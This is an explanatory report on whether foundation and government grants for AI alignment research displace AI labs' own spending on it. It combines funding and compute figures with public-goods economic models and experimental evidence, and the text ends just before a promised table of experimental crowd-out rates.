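# Does philanthropic and government money for alignment research crowd out spending by AI labs?

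## What is crowding out, and who pays for alignment research now?

In economics, crowding out is a fall in private spending on a good because a government or charity has started to pay for it. For example, when a city opens a free clinic, some donors to a nearby charitable clinic may stop giving. Crowding in is the opposite effect, a rise in private spending because of outside support. Economists have looked for both effects in charities, universities and industrial research for decades.

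The same question now applies to alignment research, which aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The companies that develop the most advanced systems, known as labs, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They employ alignment researchers and give them computing power. Foundations, individual donors and governments also pay for alignment research, mostly at nonprofit groups and universities, and the largest of these foundations has raised its giving about sixfold since 2024. This outside money may lead the labs to spend less on alignment research than they otherwise would, or more. If they spend less, part of every grant in effect pays for something else the labs want to do. Nobody has yet measured the effect.

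Crowding out is a concern here because much alignment research is a public good, meaning that many people can use it at once and it is hard to exclude those who don't pay. Suppose a university group publishes a reliable test for whether an AI model is concealing information. Every lab can use the test without limiting the others' use, and the group has no practical way to charge them. A lab that expects to get such a test for free has less reason to pay its own staff to develop one.

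"AI safety" is a broader term than "alignment". It also covers misuse (people using AI to cause harm) and security (protecting models from theft and attacks). Most available spending figures are for safety as a whole.

### A worked sum

Suppose a foundation grants $10 million to a nonprofit alignment group. A lab learns of the grant and spends $46 million on alignment research that year instead of the $50 million it would have spent.

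The crowd-out rate is the amount by which private spending falls for each outside dollar. If a foundation grants $10 million for alignment research and a lab cuts its own spending by $4 million in response, the rate is 40 per cent. The grant's additionality is the resulting increase in total research spending, here $6 million. If *G* is the grant and Δ*L* is the change it causes in the lab's spending, the crowd-out rate is −Δ*L*/*G* and total spending rises by *G* + Δ*L*. At a rate of 100 per cent, the total does not change and the foundation has only saved the lab $10 million. The rate is negative if the grant crowds in private spending. If the lab had instead spent $3 million more, the rate would be −30 per cent and total spending would have risen by $13 million.

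The $50 million figure is hard to establish because nobody observes what the lab would have spent without the grant. If the lab spent $50 million last year and would have done so again, its spending falls to $46 million. But if it spent $20 million last year and would have raised that to $50 million, its spending more than doubles to $46 million. The crowd-out rate is still 40 per cent, because the lab spends $4 million less than it would have without the grant.

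Missing growth is the more likely form of crowding out at the labs because they are growing so fast. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, finds that Anthropic's spending on computing power ("compute") roughly quadruples every year. A company growing that fast could let outside money replace much of its alignment work and still have a record budget every year.

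A lab can also cut things other than money, most clearly compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that has already committed to a stock of compute and divides it among capability research (work that makes the models more powerful), safety research and customers. Because the lab owes the money for the chips anyway, trimming safety research saves nothing and only frees chips for another use. Real labs are close to this position. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the document that the company filed before selling shares to the public. Crowding out could therefore take place inside a lab without any change in its accounts.

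Where the freed compute goes also matters. In Gan's model, taking extra safety compute from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers does not. By the same logic, freed safety compute would bring new capabilities forward if it went to capability research, but not if it went to customers.

A lab's alignment research can also lose staff. Managers can move researchers to product work, or researchers can leave for a nonprofit that has just won a grant. If they leave, the lab does less alignment research although nobody there decided to cut it, and its budget may even rise if it has to pay more to keep the remaining researchers. The same grant could therefore have different crowd-out rates depending on whether they are measured in dollars, chips or people.

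### The outside money

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It funds technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, which means bringing people into the field through courses, fellowships and similar programs. It committed $168 million to these areas in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures exclude biosecurity, which is counted separately at more than $150 million.

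Individual grants have grown too. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, goes to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for work on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy, is to get more than $70 million over two years. A first grant of $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. It was approved 12 days after the first conversation. The grant in the worked sum was about that size, which Coefficient Giving now treats as a small, quick decision. In the same announcement, it invites staff at the leading AI companies to leave and found their own projects through a scheme called Project Tailwind. Outside money can therefore affect labs' staffing as well as their budgets.

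The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's commercial arm, has far greater assets but so far gives much less. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts its interests in the company at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, made up of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. Its grants that year came to about $41 million across more than 200 organisations, or roughly 0.025 per cent of the value of its holdings. Little of that can have gone to alignment research. The Foundation lists three initial programmes: life sciences and curing diseases, "AI resilience", and civil society and philanthropy. Only AI resilience, which supports technical ways of reducing AI's risks, is close to the subject. The Foundation could fund more alignment research in future, and in September 2026 it added Paul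 Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, to its board.

Governments pay for a smaller part. Among their main programmes are these:

- Britain's AI Security Institute, which grew out of a £100 million taskforce of 2023, tests advanced models and runs the Alignment Project, a grant fund that opened in 2025 with £15 million and also takes contributions from labs.
- Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme on mathematical guarantees for the behaviour of AI systems.
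- The US National Science Foundation ran Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme that began in 2023, jointly with Open Philanthropy.
- Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its AI Safety Institute in 2024.

The three grant programmes in this list together opened with just over $110 million for several years of work. Coefficient Giving's commitments for August 2026 were about three times that amount.

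### What the labs disclose

Labs disclose much less about their safety spending than funders do about theirs. The most useful figure comes from Anthropic, whose *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* was released in September 2026. It suggests that labs publicly report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how they allocate compute, and it includes a snapshot of all three at Anthropic. Safety work accounted for about 6 per cent of the company's AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, and AI-driven research for about 12 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

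The company made this estimate about itself, and it covers a single week. A large training run starting or finishing that week would have changed the percentage even if policy stayed the same. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measures from inside the company, which would help with the problem of self-reporting and, if they report regularly, with the short period covered.

There is better evidence for Anthropic's total spending, since the company has had to disclose its finances to investors. Josh You puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at a yearly rate, against $433 million in all of 2023. That one quarter's spending is about as much as all of Anthropic's operating costs for 2025, before depreciation. Figures that Epoch AI collected from press reports imply those costs were on course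 for about $9.7 billion ($4.5 billion of revenue plus a loss of $5.2 billion).

Multiplying Anthropic's third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure by four probably overstates its annual spending at constant prices. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a news item on the company's filings, reports that this spending was $9.9 billion, or 58 per cent of revenue, up from 48 per cent in the previous quarter. It also reports that $5 billion of the total went to short-term compute, which cost markedly more than the same capacity under multi-year contracts, so some of the increase came from higher prices.

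Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using around 10 to 15 per cent of the AI compute in operation worldwide for research, training and serving customers. But there is no public figure for the share of its compute that OpenAI devotes to safety, comparable to Anthropic's 6 per cent, and no good reason to assume that the two companies divide their compute alike.

Labs also describe their own efforts differently depending on the audience. Anthropic now reports on its progress every year, and the first of the five goals in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is to solve the technical problems of AI safety. But Mowshowitz found that, in its filing for investors, the company played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. Both documents may be accurate, but a company has reason to stress the expense of safety to the public and thrift to its shareholders, so an outsider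 looking for a budget figure should expect some slant in either direction.

### A rough figure for one lab

A crude estimate of what Anthropic spends on compute for safety research is possible from a total and a percentage, but the share of all its compute that goes to research rather than serving customers is missing.

Two figures give some idea of that share. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which about $5 billion, or 71 per cent, went to research and development, according to a summary of Epoch AI's analysis on the Longterm Wiki. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs regularly disclose how they use their compute and that an independent auditor check the disclosures. Their sample disclosure has 64 per cent going to research on capabilities, 4 per cent to other research and 19 per cent to customers, so 68 per cent to research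 in all. They made up these numbers as an illustration. (The 4 points of other research are 5.9 per cent of the 68, almost the same as Anthropic's 6 per cent, perhaps because they had Anthropic's figure in mind.)

For Anthropic in late 2026, a research share of about 70 per cent looks high. It would leave less than $3 billion of the quarter's $9.9 billion in compute spending for everything else, including serving customers who paid the company $16.8 billion that quarter. The low case below therefore uses 40 per cent, which is a guess. It also treats the $5 billion of short-term compute as a one-off and excludes it, leaving $4.9 billion a quarter. That is a severe assumption but not an absurd one, because working back from revenue growth suggests that compute cost around $5.6 billion in the second quarter.

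| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Compute spending at a yearly rate | $19.6 billion | $39.6 billion |
| Share of compute that goes to research | 40% | 71% |
| Share of research compute that goes to safety | 6% | 6% |
| Safety research compute per year | $470 million | $1.7 billion |
| Part of it that is alignment research | half | all |
| Alignment research compute per year | $240 million | $1.7 billion |

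Besides the assumptions in its rows, the table assumes that the July week was typical of the year, that all "compute and infrastructure" is compute, and that Anthropic defines "AI research and development" roughly as Epoch AI or Larsen and Dean do. It also assumes that an hour of compute costs the same for safety research as for anything else, although a lab may well give some teams older chips. The table leaves out salaries, which are the main expense for some kinds of alignment research. The figures used for alignment's share of safety research, half or all, are not based on evidence.

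So the range spans a factor of seven, even for the lab that discloses the most. Crowding out would be hard to detect from figures like these. If Anthropic's safety share fell from 6 to 5 per cent, its safety research would lose roughly $80 million to $280 million of compute a year, and an estimate from one week could easily miss that. The $4 million cut in the worked example would move the share by only 0.01 to 0.05 percentage points.

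### Why the two sides do not add up

Outside money and a leading lab's money may now be of similar size, but Coefficient Giving's $1 billion and Anthropic's $240 million to $1.7 billion don't establish this, because the figures measure different things.

Funders and labs define safety spending differently. Coefficient Giving's total includes security and fieldbuilding as well as technical research, and a lab would not count a student fellowship as research compute. The boundary is also unclear for labs. In Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure, safeguard classifiers, the filters that run alongside a model to catch misuse, use 4 per cent of all compute, the same share as all the research that does not serve capabilities. A lab that counted its classifiers as safety research would double its reported effort.

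Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define capability work so that regulators or the labs themselves could limit it. They conclude that the boundaries are too fuzzy for any definition to track which work improves capabilities, and since companies may reframe their activities to fit the rules, they prefer to count doubtful cases as capability work. Measuring crowding out presents the same problem, because a lab that relabels a team can create the appearance of crowding out or crowding in without changing the team's work. Westover and Sheffield also treat work that needs little computing as negligible. That makes sense for slowing AI progress, but it would be a bad rule for alignment research, some of which is mathematics and needs hardly any compute.

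The figures also differ in timing, because a commitment is a promise to pay, often over several years, whereas the lab figure is a rate of current spending. Besides Redwood's $70 million over two years, Coefficient Giving announced $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Counted in full when the funder approves them, these two grants come to $138 million; spread over their terms, they come to about $58 million a year. New organisations take even longer to spend their grants because they have to hire first. When commitments triple within a year, as they have in 2026, grantees' research lags well behind, so a lab that reacted to research rather than announcements would have had little to react to yet.

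The two totals also cover different expenses. A grant to a nonprofit covers salaries, rent and compute, while Anthropic's 6 per cent covers only compute, which is the company's main cost. Compute spending at a lab also comes with access to unreleased models, which outside groups mostly cannot buy.

### Outside money that comes from the labs

A further complication, which will grow, is that more and more of the money counted as outside funding comes from shares in the labs themselves.

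Anthropic went public on 18 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and charities are already preparing to expand as a result, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). In *'Voluntary, revocable'*, written for *Fortune*, Canelakes (2026) describes three channels through which the money would come: a charitable fund that holds company stock, a scheme in which the company matches employees' gifts by up to three to one, and a pledge by the founders to give away 80 per cent of their holdings, worth $112 billion. The founders can revoke the pledge, while the fund is a firmer commitment. *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the fund holds 846.8 million shares, worth roughly $74 billion a few days after the listing. Each $1 change in the share price changes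 the fund's value by about $850 million, more than twice what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in all of 2025.

No one knows how much of this will go to alignment research, and the founders have not settled on recipients. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects wealth from AI to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both hold initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public. That figure covers giving to all causes, but a fortieth of it, about $1 billion, would match Coefficient Giving's current commitments to AI safety. Coefficient Giving cites a possible wave of new donations as one reason for scaling up now, so that organisations will be large enough to use the money if it comes.

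Some of this money is hard to classify as either outside money or lab spending. A founder who gives shares to an alignment nonprofit is an individual donor, and the gift does not come out of the lab's budget. A lab's own charitable fund is harder to classify. Anthropic booked a large non-cash expense for its charitable giving, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, so the gift appears in its accounts as a cost to the lab. If the fund paid for alignment research that Anthropic would otherwise have done in-house, an outsider would record a fall in lab spending and a rise in philanthropy, even though the money still came from Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation is also hard to classify, because it controls the lab whose shares it owns.

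Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of the labs "is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". This dependence also makes crowding out harder to measure. When a lab's valuation rises, the lab can raise capital more cheaply and spend more on everything, including alignment research, and its wealthy shareholders can give more away. Lab spending and outside money then rise together even if neither affects the other, which would look like crowding in. If AI shares crashed, both would fall, and grants from this source would shrink just when the labs were looking for things to cut.

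## When does theory say that outside money replaces private money?

Economists developed the standard model of why private spending falls when someone else starts to pay for charity, but the contributors in it can also be companies. Each contributor pays for something they all share, and cares about the total but not about who paid for it. According to the model's neutrality result, if a government taxes the contributors and spends the money on the same thing, they cut their own payments by exactly that amount, so the total doesn't change.

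A foundation's grant does not meet the conditions for the neutrality result, because the foundation spends its own money and not the labs'. Even so, in the example below, $9 million from a foundation displaces about $8 million of spending by two labs. Displacement is much smaller only if the labs have a private return, a benefit that a lab gains only by doing the research itself.

### The neutrality result

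Warr (1982), in *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity*, considered donors who give to the poor because they care how the poor live. If the government taxes these donors and gives the money to the poor, the donors give a dollar less for every dollar transferred. Further transfers leave the poor better off only once the donors have stopped giving.

A year later, Warr (1983) proved a more general version in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*. When several people voluntarily pay for one public good, moving income from one of them to another does not change the total they contribute. This holds even if some of them would give away more of an extra dollar than others, a difference that economists had assumed would change the total.

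The proof has two steps. Each person divides their income between private consumption and the public good, taking the others' payments as given. At the best division, the last dollar is worth the same to that person in either use. The value of a dollar paid towards the public good depends on the total amount of the good, *G*, and the value of a dollar kept depends on how much the person consumes. So for any given *G*, person *i* has only one best level of private consumption, *fᵢ*(*G*), whatever their income.

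The second step adds up everyone's budget. Total income *Y*, less what the group spends on the public good, must equal the sum of their private consumption:

*Y* − *G* = *f*₁(*G*) + *f*₂(*G*) + … + *fₙ*(*G*)

The only unknown is *G*, and individual incomes affect it only through their sum, *Y*. A transfer within the group doesn't change *Y*, so *G* and everyone's private consumption stay the same. Someone who loses $5 must therefore contribute exactly $5 less to the public good.

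Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, extended the result and showed that neutrality holds only for small transfers, since large ones change who contributes. They also showed that under weak assumptions the model has exactly one Nash equilibrium, a set of payments at which nobody would gain by changing their own. If there were several equilibria, a transfer might move the group from one to another.

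Their argument needs no calculus, as Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019) explain in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of this literature. Suppose one contributor loses $5 and contributes $5 less, while another gains $5 and contributes $5 more. Both consume what they did before, and total contributions are unchanged. Everyone therefore faces the same choice as before the transfer and has no reason to choose differently. The argument fails if the first contributor was giving only $3, because they cannot cut that by $5.

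*An Empirical Test of Neutrality and the Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (Brunner, 1997) treats the government as another contributor, so a tax that pays for the public good is also a transfer from one contributor to another. If the taxpayer was already giving at least the amount of the tax, the total contributed does not change. If the taxpayer was giving less, or nothing, crowding out is only partial.

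### Money from outside the group

To see what a foundation's money does, suppose that *n* identical labs each have a budget *w*. Each chooses its own spending on alignment research, *g*, to maximise

(1 − *a*)·ln(*w* − *g*) + *a*·ln(*G*)

Here *G* is total spending on alignment research, including outside money *X*. (In the earlier example, *G* was the grant.) The lab has *w* − *g* left for everything else, and *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight it puts on alignment research. The logarithm, ln, makes each further dollar worth less than the one before.

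The lab's best choice makes the last dollar worth the same in both uses:

(1 − *a*)/(*w* − *g*) = *a*/*G*, so *w* − *g* = (1 − *a*)*G*/*a*

This is the *f*(*G*) of Warr's proof. Adding it up over the *n* labs, which together spend *G* − *X*, gives

*nw* − (*G* − *X*) = *n*(1 − *a*)*G*/*a*

and solving for the total gives

*G* = *a*(*nw* + *X*) / (*n*(1 − *a*) + *a*)

Each outside dollar therefore raises the total by *a*/(*n*(1 − *a*) + *a*), and the labs' own spending falls by the rest of the dollar. With two labs and *a* = 0.2, the total rises by 0.2/1.8, or 11 cents. The table shows the amounts, in millions of dollars, when each lab has a budget of 100.

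| Source of the outside money | Amount | Each lab spends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.1 | 22.2 |
| A foundation | 9 | 7.1 | 23.2 |
| A tax of 4.5 on each lab | 9 | 6.6 | 22.2 |
| A foundation | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| A foundation | 40 | 0 | 40 |

When the foundation gives 9, the labs cut their own spending by 8, a crowd-out rate of 89 per cent. If a government instead collects the 9 from the labs, they cut their spending by the full 9, and the rate is 100 per cent, as the neutrality result requires. Total spending therefore rises by 1 with the foundation's money and doesn't change with the government's.

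That 1 comes entirely from the labs having more to spend. In the formula, outside money *X* appears in the same place as the labs' own budgets *nw*, so a grant of 9 for alignment research has the same effect on the total as an unrestricted gift of 9 to the labs. The labs would spend most of that gift on other things. Labelling the money "for alignment research" makes no difference as long as the labs were already spending more than 9 on alignment research.

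When the labs are identical, the formula implies that the share of each outside dollar that adds to total alignment spending equals the share of its budget that each lab would spend on alignment research without outside money. In the example, both are 11 per cent. The rough estimates in the previous section put alignment research at about 1 to 4 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending. If every lab were like that, and the model were right, a foundation's dollar would add 1 to 4 cents to the total. I would not take this as a forecast, because the model leaves out everything a lab gains from its own research, but it shows that the pure version of the theory can predict almost complete crowding out.

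In the model, a foundation also has a reason to step in, because each lab counts only its own benefit from the research it pays for and ignores the other lab's. If the two labs could make a binding agreement, each would spend 20, and both would be better off with a total of 40 than with 22.2. Outside money is an expensive way to close this gap, since the foundation must spend 25 to raise the total by the first 2.8.

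### Contributors who give nothing

Once outside money reaches 25, the labs have cut their own spending to zero, and every further dollar raises total spending by a dollar. A small grant and a very large one can therefore have quite different crowd-out rates. A grant of 40 displaces the labs' 22.2 and adds 17.8 to total spending. Its average crowd-out rate is 56 per cent, with a rate of 89 per cent on the first 25 and zero on the rest.

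Roberts (1984), in *A Positive Model of Private Charity and Public Transfers*, argued that public aid had ended altruistic private giving to the poor in the United States. In his model, voters set public aid higher than altruistic taxpayers would prefer, so those taxpayers stop giving to the poor. If alignment funding went the same way, the labs would stop funding the shared part of the work and leave it to outsiders. Additional grants would then add their full amount to total spending, because there would be no lab spending left to displace.

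In the example, the labs stop paying when outside money is only 12.5 per cent more than they would have spent on their own. The figures for actual spending are too imprecise to show whether funders are close to that point.

A lab may also spend nothing on alignment research even before outside money arrives. If the two budgets are 120 and 80 instead of 100 each, the larger lab pays for all the research, 24, and the smaller one pays nothing because it already gets more research for free than it would buy. If a foundation then adds 9, the larger lab cuts its spending by 7.2 and the total rises by 1.8. The same happens if a government takes the 9 from the smaller lab, because that lab has no research spending to cut. So a levy on AI companies to fund alignment research would leave total spending on it unchanged only to the extent that the levy fell on companies already paying for such research,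 and took no more from each than it was already spending.

Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that in the pure model the fraction of people who contribute shrinks towards zero as the population grows. Millions of people do give to charity, so he concluded that the model has little predictive power there. Bernheim (1986) had also found that the model's central assumption, that people care about their own gifts only because these add to the total, has untenable implications. Andreoni's objection has less force for labs, because there are only a few of them and it would not be strange if the largest paid for most of the shared research.

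### Adding a private return

*Giving with Impure Altruism* (Andreoni, 1989) proposes that donors also get a "warm glow" from the act of giving, so it matters to them whether they give $100 or someone else does. The equivalent for a lab is the private return on its own research, which might include expertise, a better product or a good reputation. A grant to a university group would not replace these. The section "Which alignment research would labs pay for anyway?" covers whether such gains are large enough to make alignment research pay for itself.

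In the two-lab example, the weight of 0.2 on alignment research can be split equally between the shared benefit and the private return. Each lab then maximises

0.8·ln(100 − *g*) + 0.1·ln(*G*) + 0.1·ln(*g*)

Without outside money, each lab spends 15.8, for a total of 31.6. With 9 from a foundation, each lab spends 14.7, and the total rises to 38.5. The foundation's money displaces only about 2.1 of the labs' own spending, a crowd-out rate of 23 per cent instead of 89.

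Neutrality also fails. If the 9 comes from a tax on the two labs, their spending falls by 3.5 and the total still rises by 5.5. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, considered this the approach's main attraction because he found the pure model's predictions extreme and implausible.

How much the labs cut depends heavily on the split between the two kinds of benefit:

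| Weight on shared benefit | Weight on private return | Lab spending without outside money | Lab spending displaced by 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 22.2 | 8.0 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 27.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 31.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 35.9 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 40.0 | 0 |

Moving just a quarter of the weight to the private return halves the amount of lab spending that outside money displaces. It also raises what labs spend to begin with, because a lab earns its private return only through its own spending.

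With equal weights, each lab in the model keeps spending at least 11.1 however much money comes from outside. This minimum is an artefact of the logarithm, which makes the first dollar of a lab's own research extremely valuable to it. A real lab's private return on that first dollar could be much smaller, and the lab might then stop spending altogether.

A private return can also make displacement fall, rather than rise, as more labs join. In the pure model, the first outside dollar displaces 89 cents with two labs and 98 cents with ten. With the equal split, it displaces 28 cents with two labs and 8 cents with ten.

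Ribar and Wilhelm (2002), in *Altruistic and Joy-of-Giving Motivations in Charitable Behavior*, explain the reversal by two opposing forces. Each additional donor offsets part of the increase that remains after the others have cut their giving, which pushes crowding out towards 100 per cent. But additional donors also raise the total, so a further dollar of the shared benefit matters less, and each donor comes to give mainly for the private return. For many of the utility functions that economists commonly use, the second force dominates when the number of donors is very large, and crowding out disappears. Partial crowding out occurs in a very large group only by mathematical coincidence, but one would expect it with a handful of labs.

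### When own and outside research interact

A private return can make crowding out smaller, but *Crowding In with Impure Altruism* (Kotchen and Wagner, 2023) showed that it can also make crowding out larger or turn it into crowding in. After Andreoni's papers, economists had generally assumed that a private return makes crowding out smaller.

The usual conclusion rests on the assumption that the value of the private return does not depend on how much of the public good there is. Earlier work made this assumption without stating it. The formula with three logarithms has the same assumption built in because it adds the benefits together, so crowding in is impossible in the table above, whatever the weights.

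Kotchen and Wagner drop the assumption. They point out that a contributor's own dollar buys both the shared benefit and the private return, in fixed proportions, while an outside dollar buys only the shared benefit. The contributor's response to outside money depends on whether having more of one makes the other more or less valuable. If they are complements, meaning each makes the other more valuable, the contributor could spend either more or less.

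For a lab, crowding in might happen like this. An outside group publishes better methods for finding out what a model has learned, and the lab's own researchers can now do more with each hour of work. The lab then has a reason to hire more of them. This can be put into the two-lab example by letting the foundation's 9 raise the weight on the private return as well. If the weight goes from 0.1 to about 0.111, the labs spend the same 31.6 as they did without the grant. If it goes to 0.12, they spend 33.2, and the grant has crowded in 1.6. So outside research would have to make the labs' own research only about a tenth more rewarding to cancel the crowding out in this case. (This is a simplification of Kotchen and Wagner's argument, not their own model.)

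The same link can also increase crowding out. If a lab responds to a grant by laying off some alignment researchers, it has fewer people who understand the field and can make less use of what outsiders publish. Alignment research as a whole is then worth less to the lab, which gives it a reason to cut further. In one of Kotchen and Wagner's numerical examples, if other contributors do not react, a contributor without a private return cuts its own spending by 60 cents for each outside dollar. With a private return, it cuts 70 cents.

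Kotchen and Wagner show that the size of the crowd-out rate does not reliably show whether donors had a private return, although many economists have inferred one from rates below 100 per cent. Crowding in is better evidence of a private return, because under the usual assumptions it cannot occur in the pure model. The next section, "What have experiments and studies of charities found?", covers the results of such tests.

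### Where labs depart from the assumptions

**The basic model assumes one uniform good.** A dollar of research counts the same whoever spends it and whatever it funds. Warr noted that his proof does not extend directly to two or more public goods, because the number of equations no longer matches the number of unknowns. Later economists found that neutrality can still hold if some contributors pay for more than one good. Faias and colleagues give an example with three people. The first pays for good A, the second for both A and B, and the third for B. If income moves from the first to the third, the second shifts money from B to A, and both totals stay the same.

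In alignment research, a grant for one type of work may therefore reduce lab spending on another. If a foundation funds interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, a lab that pays for both interpretability and testing could move some of its own money to testing. A rival that pays only for testing could then spend less on it. Comparing only interpretability budgets would miss the rival's cut. But if no lab pays for a type of research or any close substitute, grants for it have no lab spending to displace.

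Outside and in-house research may also differ in quality, so a low crowd-out rate in dollars can simply mean that the outside research is a poor replacement for the labs' own. Suppose that a foundation's dollar buys half as much useful research as a lab's, perhaps because its grantees cannot work with unreleased models. In the pure two-lab model, a grant of 9 then displaces 4 of lab spending instead of 8, and the crowd-out rate falls from 89 to 44 per cent. But useful research rises by the equivalent of only 0.5 of lab spending, instead of 1.

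The model assumes that each lab knows what everyone else is spending. In reality, foundations announce their grants, but labs publish very little about their alignment budgets. Suppose both labs read about the grant of 9 and each assumes the other will keep spending 11.1. Each then cuts its own spending to 3.9. Together they cut 14.4, which is more than the grant, so total spending including the grant falls from 22.2 to 16.8. If they discover the mistake a year later and each assumes the other will stay at 3.9, they both raise their spending to 9.7, which is too high. It takes several rounds for each lab's spending to settle near 7.1.

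Uncertainty can also change the result when everyone reasons perfectly. *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods* assumes that contributors do not know one another's incomes, and shows that crowding out can then be less than, equal to or more than one for one. Ignorance could also protect lab spending, because a research manager who does not know about a grant will not cut a budget in response to it.

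**Simultaneous choice.** In the model, everyone decides at once, but funders and labs can react to each other, and the order in which they commit affects who pays. If the foundation waits for the labs to set their budgets and promises to bring the total up to 24, nothing a lab spends below that level changes the total, so neither lab spends anything and the foundation pays the full 24. If the foundation instead fixes its grant at 16 in advance and refuses to go higher, the labs add 8 and the total is the same. Filling gaps is therefore expensive if the labs can anticipate it. It is also a natural policy for a funder who wants to support neglected work, and a funder that can approve grants as quickly as Coefficient Giving will find it hard to convince anyone that no more money is coming.

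Labs can exploit timing in the same way. If one of the two labs could commit first, it would spend nothing, knowing that the other would then spend 20. Their total would be lower than the 22.2 they spend when neither can move first.

Each lab may also expect its rivals to spend more when it does. Faias and colleagues report that when contributors expect this of each other, the total is higher than in the standard model. Transfers among the contributors still leave the total unchanged, as long as the expected response is constant. So a lab that expects its rivals to follow will spend more on alignment research, but that alone does not mean a tax-funded programme will increase total spending.

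The example gives each lab a fixed budget of 100, but real labs raise new capital all the time. In the pure model, this flexibility increases crowding out. Suppose a lab can raise as much money as it likes at a constant cost. It funds research until the last dollar is worth just what the capital costs. If the lab gains only the shared benefit, that point depends only on total research spending. An outside dollar doesn't change the total at which the labs stop, so they cut their own spending by a full dollar. The foundation added 11 cents in the example because its money relaxed a fixed budget, which these labs don't have.

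Chips are a partial exception because, in the short run, a lab has a fixed stock of them to divide, as in Gan's model. The fixed-budget formula may therefore suit compute better than it suits money.

The labs are also large enough to affect the prices they pay. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good*, a theoretical paper on countries as contributors, shows that neutrality holds only if contributors ignore how their own payments change relative prices. If they take this into account, neutrality fails even when all the countries are identical. Unlike a household giving to public radio, a company that buys billions of dollars' worth of computing power cannot safely ignore these effects, so even a tax that took from each lab exactly what it was already spending on alignment research might change total spending on it.

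## What have experiments and studies of charities found?

Crowding out is large in laboratory experiments but small or absent in most studies of real charities. De Wit and Bekkers (2017) pooled the results of earlier research in *Government support and charitable donations* and found that a $1 increase in government support went with an average fall of $0.64 in private donations in experiments and an average rise of $0.06 in other studies.

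Labs are more like the people in the experiments than like ordinary donors, because they are few in number, know a lot about the research they fund, and don't receive fundraising letters. The higher figure, from the experiments, is therefore the better starting point for alignment research that benefits all labs equally. It is probably too high for research that also brings a lab a private return, because the experiments were designed to exclude such returns.

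### Forced contributions in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, Andreoni (1993) had 108 economics students play a game for money. In each round, three players each had seven tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund. Tokens in the fund raised the earnings of all three, while tokens a player kept benefited only that player. If everyone put in three, each earned 61 cents, and nobody could earn more by changing only their own choice. If everyone put in six, each earned $1.09, but a player could earn $2.10 by putting in nothing while the other two put in six.

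Some of the students had to put in at least two tokens each, as a tax. The neutrality result predicts that they would voluntarily add one token instead of three, keeping the total at three. They put in 3.35 tokens on average, including the tax, while the untaxed players put in 2.78. The two-token tax raised contributions by only 0.57 tokens, so 71.5 per cent of it was crowded out.

Part of this increase was automatic. Untaxed players contributed no tokens or only one about 16 per cent of the time, and the tax made those choices impossible. Raising those contributions to two tokens would lift the untaxed average by about 0.25 tokens, even if nobody became more willing to contribute. Without that part of the increase, the crowd-out rate is about 84 per cent.

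Players kept the same partners for four rounds at a time. In the fourth round, when they could no longer influence what those partners did next, the unadjusted rate was also 84 per cent, compared with 67 per cent in the first three. Labs expect to keep dealing with each other, so the earlier rounds may be the better comparison.

Chan, Godby and colleagues (1998) ran a similar experiment at McMaster University in Canada, described in *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods*, and also tested a larger tax. Sixty people played in groups of three with 20 tokens each, and their partners changed every round. Each person faced a tax of zero, three or five tokens at different times. The standard theory predicted an average contribution of five tokens, including the tax, in every case.

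The table shows the crowd-out rates in both experiments, before and after removing the automatic part of the increase. The adjusted rates were calculated for this report from the published averages and frequencies.

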